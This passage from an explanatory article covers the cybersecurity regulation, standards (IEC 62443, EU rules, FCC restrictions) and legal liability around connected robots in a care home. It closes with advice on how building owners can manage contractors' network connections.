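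Makers can apply for an exemption, but *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley, says they must commit to a plan to move production to the US. Wiley also reports that the FCC has for the first time waived its rules to let a maker change the hardware of an already approved robot. If other makers also need waivers, the restriction could delay hardware changes that would make existing robots safer. An American-made robot could have the same undocumented modem as a foreign one, so buyers still need to test American-made robots. The EU has no equivalent restriction on humanoids, according to Humanoid Guide.

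IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, comes closest to covering the whole chain. It divides a site into zones of equipment with similar security needs, joined by controlled connections called "conduits". The owner sets a target security level for each zone and then chooses measures to reach it. In the care home, the robot, lift, heating and contractor's router might each be a zone, and someone would have to justify every conduit. The standard was written for factories, and a small home would need a much shorter version.

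Compliance with IEC 62443 won't automatically satisfy EU law. In July 2026, the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) reported that draft EU standards for products such as firewalls and routers draw heavily on IEC 62443. But according to the guide, several parts of IEC 62443 itself were unlikely to appear in the EU's official list. Following a listed standard gives a maker the legal presumption that its product complies.

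### Who is liable when nobody created the whole path

Suppose an outsider reaches the care home's robot through the four-step chain and drives it into a resident, who breaks a hip. The robot maker, the lift installer and the heating contractor can each show that their part worked as agreed. Liability would depend on the country and the contracts, but the resident's most obvious claim would be against the home, because it owes its residents reasonable care and is the only party with some control over all four steps.

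If the home were sued for negligence in England, the court would ask what a reasonable home in its position would have done, so the home would not automatically lose. It would be in a stronger position if its manager had listed the connections and questioned the contractors, even if the manager had still missed the chain. If a contractor had also been careless, for example by leaving a factory password on the router, the court could divide the damages between the contractor and the home. Larger healthcare providers in the EU also have a duty under the NIS2 Directive to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers.

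Under product liability, an injured person can claim without proving carelessness but normally has to show that a product was defective, which is difficult if every product worked as designed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, should make some of these claims easier. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of connecting a product to others. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive might still not cover harm caused by a chain of products that are each sound. In the UK, the government has asked the Law Commission to review product liability, and CMS, another law firm, reported plans for a consultation in the second half of 2026.

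The FDA rightly calls medical device security a responsibility shared by makers, hospitals, health workers and patients, but each of them can easily assume that somebody else is checking the connections between systems. A building's owner can prevent this by naming one person or firm in writing as responsible for those connections, with the authority to refuse new ones. Each contractor's agreement can then require it to disclose the connections it makes and remove them when the work ends. To encourage removal, the owner could withhold the final payment until the contractor has taken out equipment such as its router.
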